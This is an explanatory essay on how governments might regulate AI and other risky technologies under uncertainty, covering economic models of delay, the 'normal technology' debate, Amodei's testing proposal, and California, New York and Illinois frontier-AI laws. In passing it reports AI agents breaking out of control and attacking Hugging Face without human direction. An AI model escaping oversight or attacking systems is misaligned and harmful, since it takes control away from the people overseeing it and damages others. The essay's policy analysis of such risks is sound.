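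Private firms move too fast in this model because they ignore some of the harm to other people. In one version, they count only the square root of the damage they could do, so the most dangerous sectors adopt the 2.6% technology after about 31 years instead of 43. Firms may also adopt it in the wrong order. Automated disinformation might be profitable for a social media company and terrible for democracy, so social media could be among the first sectors to adopt the technology when it should be among the last.

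A tax equal to the expected harm that firms ignore would make them account for it. At the start, the tax would take about 99% of the most dangerous sectors' output, which is nearly a ban. After 40 years without harm, it would take about 16%. If officials can't set a separate tax for each sector, they can use a sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and makes high-risk ones wait until a set date.

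The example shows that a delay of decades can make sense even for risk-neutral people who think a disaster is unlikely. But its dates are not a forecast, because the 59-year figure depends on the 3.8% growth rate being very close to the model's 4% discount rate. The example also leaves out foreign rivals and treats damage only as a finite loss of output, so it doesn't cover extinction.

A more serious limitation is that people in the model learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call this learning by waiting. They contrast it with learning by doing, where we discover a technology's faults only by using it and so learn nothing about them under a ban. They propose a cap on how fast a firm may scale up the technology, which the regulator raises or freezes as evidence arrives. In their model,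 this cap gives the public the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how its interests differ from the public's. They also show that it is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a good reason to abandon partway through.

Other economists would restrict technologies less in advance. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability after a harm works better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios, depending on how large the harm could be compared with the benefits. This fits the judgment-proof problem, in which liability stops working when the damage exceeds what a firm owns. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend first deciding whether an AI system can go straight to the public or needs a sandbox trial, then using the trial's results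 to decide whether to release or withdraw it. A sandbox trial would work for a hiring program but is less reassuring for a model that might break out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people should treat AI as a tool they can and should stay in control of. They expect its economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around them, and the gains barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because attackers can use AI without reorganising a business.

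They object to what they call extraordinary interventions, not to all regulation. They identify these interventions by three features: they act on harm that is only anticipated, burden parties who don't directly cause the harm, and bypass the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The table applies their criteria to three measures.

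| Measure | Acts on anticipated harm | Burdens parties who don't cause it | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory accident reports | No | Slightly | No |
| A licence for frontier models, created by Congress | Yes | Yes, if the danger is misuse | No |
| An emergency order withdrawing a model | Usually | Yes, if the danger is misuse | Yes |

The middle column depends on which danger a government has in mind. A rule that restricts a model's developer burdens someone other than the culprit if a terrorist misuses the model, but if the developer loses control of it, there is no other culprit. The second criterion therefore protects AI companies much less from rules about losing control than from rules about misuse.

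Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two ways of dealing with misuse. Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models. Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Treaties, inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. This was possible partly because bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck in AI, where rivals match the best models within months. If a government relies on keeping a capability secret, it has no other defence once the secret leaks.

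Their comparison is too pessimistic about controls on chips. Training a frontier model still takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Restricting chips can therefore slow rivals that want to build such models, though it doesn't stop people from copying a model that is already public.

Their main example of resilience is computer security. Worms and viruses did billions of dollars of damage in the early years of the internet, and teenagers brought down some of the largest websites. People responded by building safer browsers and operating systems, installing patches more quickly and paying outsiders to report flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Programs that search for flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have used them well. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the same authors expected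 automated searching to keep favouring defenders unless the balance between offence and defence changed.

The balance between attackers and defenders may now be changing. GLM-5.3 cheaply turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, and hackers attacked PHP servers before most owners could install the patches. These cases strengthen the argument for helping hospitals and power companies defend themselves, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but they also cast doubt on whether those organizations will have time to do so without some delay in releasing the most dangerous models.

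In biology, advocates of resilience would defend against the later steps of an attack. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work against attackers whether or not they use AI. But even an excellent screening system will miss some orders, and a society that detects a new pandemic still needs months to make a vaccine. Resilience is much better suited to many small harms than to a single harm that spreads by itself.

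The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of their account of jobs and growth but rejects their conclusion about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls their original essay one of the wisest pieces of writing on AI, then considers what would happen if it were wrong. Earlier technologies didn't improve themselves. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." If AI models build better models, governments could face dangerous new abilities before their laws covered the old ones. He stresses that new abilities can surprise even the developers and suggests that this may force governments to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

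Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Thompson doesn't say where such restrictions would end. They ask whether he would license every release or stop researchers from moving abroad. The concern is fair, because a government that can block one product can usually find a reason to block another. But people can limit a power before they grant it, and drug regulators have blocked products for decades without taking over the rest of the economy.

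Events since May have favoured Thompson on the speed of progress in AI models, which now help to build their own successors. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that the economy will take decades to absorb these advances. The danger from a model that its developer can't control depends much more on how fast models improve than on how fast the economy absorbs them.

### Expecting superintelligence and opposing most rules

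Someone can expect AI to be an extreme technology and still oppose most regulation. Dean Ball, the lead writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that he saw an 80% to 90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years. He also said that premature rules could lock society into a bad arrangement and "bring about the world that we do not want."

Ball thinks people don't yet know whether AI companies will end up more like utilities or more like Standard Oil. If a few of them become overwhelmingly powerful, people may need open-weight models to counter that power, but a rule written today to stop rogue AI might already have eliminated those models. He also doubts that regulators should keep defining their targets by the computing power used in training, and would rather regulate companies than individual models. He opposed SB 1047 but backed its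 milder successor in 2025, after the new reasoning models had impressed him.

He makes one exception, for catastrophic misuse. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that national defence is one of the main reasons to have a state, and that AI companies effectively couldn't pay the damages from the largest disasters. He also expects the national security agencies to seize control of frontier AI once they understand what it can do. To prevent that, he wants private bodies to check the laboratories' safety and stand between them and the state.

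Ball's fear of a sudden government takeover is a good reason to write narrow rules early, before a frightened government rushes to write broad ones. But his own reasoning supports a broader exception than the one he makes. He leaves out the possibility that AI will harm people without anyone misusing it, because he is sceptical that this will happen. Yet no criminal was directing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The externality is also the same with or without misuse, because no company can pay for a disaster that costs far more than the company is worth.

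### Amodei's two worries about regulators

Until 2026, Anthropic mostly supported rules that required AI companies to disclose information. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, thought nobody knew enough in 2023 and 2024 to write stricter rules. In June 2026 he decided this had changed, mainly because Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown how much damage AI could do in cyberattacks.

Amodei now wants independent testers to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Either a government agency or private firms under government inspection could run the tests, which is close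 to what Ball wants.

This is effectively a licensing system. Narayanan and Kapoor object that criminals ignore licences, and that as training gets cheaper, a regulator has to watch more and more developers. They also object that if only a few companies get permission, everyone depends on the same few models and only those companies' employees can study them in depth. These objections are strongest against a licence meant to keep a capability out of criminals' hands forever. A licence can still help if it catches a dangerous fault at one of the few companies that currently build frontier models.

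They also predict that governments that restrict a technology before harm is shown will keep demanding more restrictions. Amodei's own proposals partly support this prediction. In June he proposed only testing and security measures, though he said tougher ones might be necessary later. By November he also wanted a limit on the speed of self-improvement and a rule tying capability to safety. He would say the danger had grown, and the models had improved a great deal. Still, legislators who vote for mandatory testing should expect him to propose further restrictions.

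Amodei has the opposite worry about medicine. He expects AI to produce many more good drugs, including some for currently untreatable diseases, and thinks they will overwhelm regulators. American or European approval typically takes seven to eight years. He wants regulators to decide now under what conditions they would accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, and AI-generated comparison groups in place of some trial patients.

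It is reasonable to want stricter rules for AI models and looser ones for the drugs they help design. A bad drug mostly harms people who chose to take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. People also die waiting for good drugs, and they seldom know which one would have saved them. But thalidomide seemed safe before it was found to cause birth defects, so regulators should accept a prediction in place of a test only after the same method has correctly predicted many real test results. Anthropic would profit if regulators accepted AI evidence sooner, so they shouldn't rely on its judgement about when the methods are good enough.

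### What the law requires in late 2026

Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier AI. The first was California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the law.

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
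| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, a state office that can write further rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar disclosure, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The New York legislature agreed to change the RAISE Act after the governor first signed it in December 2025, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version in March. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, every frontier developer must publish a report before deploying a new frontier model, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a full safety framework.

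Illinois went furthest. It is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's bill text defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. That is the scale of a plane crash or a bad storm, so the law will probably apply long before anything like an extinction risk appears.

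The penalties are small. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. These laws will work mainly by giving information to journalists, investors and other officials.

They also let lawmakers learn more before legislating further. The text of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), states that models from smaller companies may become dangerous in future and that the state may then need more legislation. The law is a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma because it makes companies produce the evidence lawmakers would need to write a better one. But it does little about a danger that appears suddenly.

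The three laws are similar enough to work almost as a national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes an emerging common model. The federal government may block it, however. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes his objection to "50 discordant" state standards. Fifty different sets of rules would be a nuisance for companies, but so far they face only three, which are closely alike.

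In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

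A ban on superintelligence would have to define it before anyone has built it, the same problem that made SB 1047's threshold obsolete. Developers could work around a definition that is too narrow, while one that is too broad would cover harmless software. The narrower proposal has the advantage of targeting something companies already do, but nearly every programmer at an AI company now uses AI, so Congress would have to decide how much AI assistance to allow.

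### The organism nobody has made

In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that researchers should not create mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and life uses only one of them. Natural proteins contain left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

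Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably struggle to attack them too. If mirror bacteria escaped and found enough to eat, they might infect people, animals and plants across much of the world, and nobody would know how to remove them. A group that included some scientists who had worked towards making such cells thought it would take at least another ten years to make them. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

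A restriction on creating mirror cells would come about as early as a restriction can, and it is easy to defend. Hardly anyone would lose money by it. Chemists can already make single mirror molecules, some of which might be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who called for the restriction wanted that work to continue. The line between a molecule and a living cell that can reproduce is also much clearer than the line between a strong AI model and a superintelligent one.

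The call for restraint on mirror bacteria is hardly extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria. It is based on anticipated harm, but it restrains only the people who would create the organism, and it relies on open discussion among scientists and funders. It also avoids the worst part of the Collingridge dilemma, because no industry or group of patients depends on mirror bacteria yet.

The evidence is still indirect. The only conclusive test of whether a mirror bacterium could spread in the wild would be to make one and release it. Researchers can learn something from safer experiments, such as exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, but some of the reasoning will remain theoretical as long as the restriction works. A voluntary agreement can't stop a laboratory that refuses to join. Governments could make the agreement binding now with little disruption, but would find that harder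 once a company had invested in mirror bacteria.

### What to do when nobody knows which view is right

AI already has customers, investors and many lobbyists, so governments can't repeat the approach taken to mirror bacteria. They also have to choose policies before they know whether Thompson or his opponents are right, and estimates of the risk vary too widely to settle the question. There are three main ideas for choosing policies under this uncertainty.

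| Policy | If AI stays normal | If AI becomes superintelligent soon | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures useful either way | Fewer accidents and attacks | Some help | Nobody pays for them or carries them out |
| Powers with a trigger | Almost no burden | Government can act at once | The trigger is wrong, or nobody notices it |
| Radical optionality | Wasted taxpayers' money | Better-informed officials | Officials hesitate or abuse their powers |

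Early warning systems, defences for hospitals and protection for whistleblowers are useful whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies "no regret", and nearly everyone in the debate about superintelligence can support them. Competition and open releases don't qualify, since Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A government could subsidise better security at power companies without taking a side in that debate, but if it subsidises the release of powerful open models, it is relying on AI remaining a normal technology.

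Such measures are difficult because they require many organisations to do dull work well. A government can restrict an AI company with one order, whereas protecting every hospital takes money, staff and years of cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that American governments are bad at this, and suspect that is partly why dramatic restrictions look attractive. Even excellent security at every hospital would provide little protection from a hostile superintelligent AI. The measures are worth taking regardless, but someone who fears an AI takeover can't treat them as sufficient.

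A power with a trigger can be used only after an event specified in advance occurs. Congress could decide, for example, that officials may halt the release of any model that gives substantial help with making a pandemic virus. Winter and Bullock recommend such "if-then" rules as one way to keep AI regulation flexible. These rules cost companies almost nothing if the danger never appears, and lawmakers can debate the threshold calmly, before any company has billions of dollars at stake.

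SB 1047's trigger used the price of training as a stand-in for danger, which became less reliable as the price fell. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, which is faster than passing a new law but gives more power to unelected officials. A trigger that measures danger directly is better in principle but harder to apply. METR wasn't confident that its own methods would detect an increase in risk from Anthropic's models, so restrictions that depended on such an assessment might never take effect.

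*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a more ambitious form of early restriction. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has suggested that outside assessors cap the existential risk from each company at 1% a month. Even that would allow each company a risk of about 11% over a year. Governments would also want to promise that the cap won't delay AI long enough for a rival to catch up, which Gan takes to be 12 months.

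Gan shows that a government may be unable to keep both promises. In one scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything, and the permitted delay can extend this to 30 months. By the end, safety research has to make the most capable model 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computers working on safety, the research takes about 17 months. The company could finish in time, although it also needs computers to build the model. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months wouldn't be enough even with all the computers working on safety.

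In the scenario, a company that spends the extra time on safety first can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but its customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project and is far above most estimates, but the difficulty doesn't depend on that figure. A law with both a safety limit and a deadline should specify which takes priority if they conflict, because officials may not discover the conflict until the deadline arrives.

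Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost any amount of money on being able to regulate well later. Officials would collect confidential reports from AI companies, test models, protect whistleblowers, hire experts at competitive salaries and help laboratories guard their model weights against theft. The burden on companies would be light. A reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months.

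Governments need years to hire experts and set up secure ways of sharing information, so they have to start before an emergency. Winter and Bullock begin their argument with this weakness. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much money as the United States gives its American equivalent. Winter and Bullock also oppose stripping states of their power to regulate AI before Congress has put anything in its place. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

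The claim that even a 95% chance of wasting the money wouldn't matter goes too far. The same reasoning could justify almost any spending on almost any transformative technology, and money wasted on useless AI offices can't pay for vaccines. But the argument doesn't need that claim, because a few billion dollars a year would be a modest sum for the United States to spend on understanding a technology in which companies invest hundreds of billions.

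Critics worry that a government with new tools will look for reasons to use them. For this reason, Winter and Bullock do not recommend broader emergency powers. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for wartime and foreign enemies to punish an American company over a contract. But a president might need those same powers to stop a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock instead recommend tools such as testing and reporting, which are harder to use against a political opponent.

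The opposite failure, in which officials may see the danger clearly but have no legal power to stop it, seems at least as likely. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, and an excellent agency report wouldn't necessarily make it act faster. Preparation therefore works much better if Congress has already approved a trigger for action. The agency would supply the evidence, and the law would define what the agency may then do, such as delay a release for 90 days while a court reviews the decision.

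Such a law should also have an end date, perhaps after three years, so that Congress has to look at the evidence again. Without one, if AI turned out to be a normal technology, companies would have to keep running pointless tests until the requirements were repealed. But an end date would also give AI companies a chance to make the law expire by lobbying Congress to delay renewal. Congress might therefore set a later end date for the reporting requirements, which cost companies little and would help it judge whether the rest was worth renewing.
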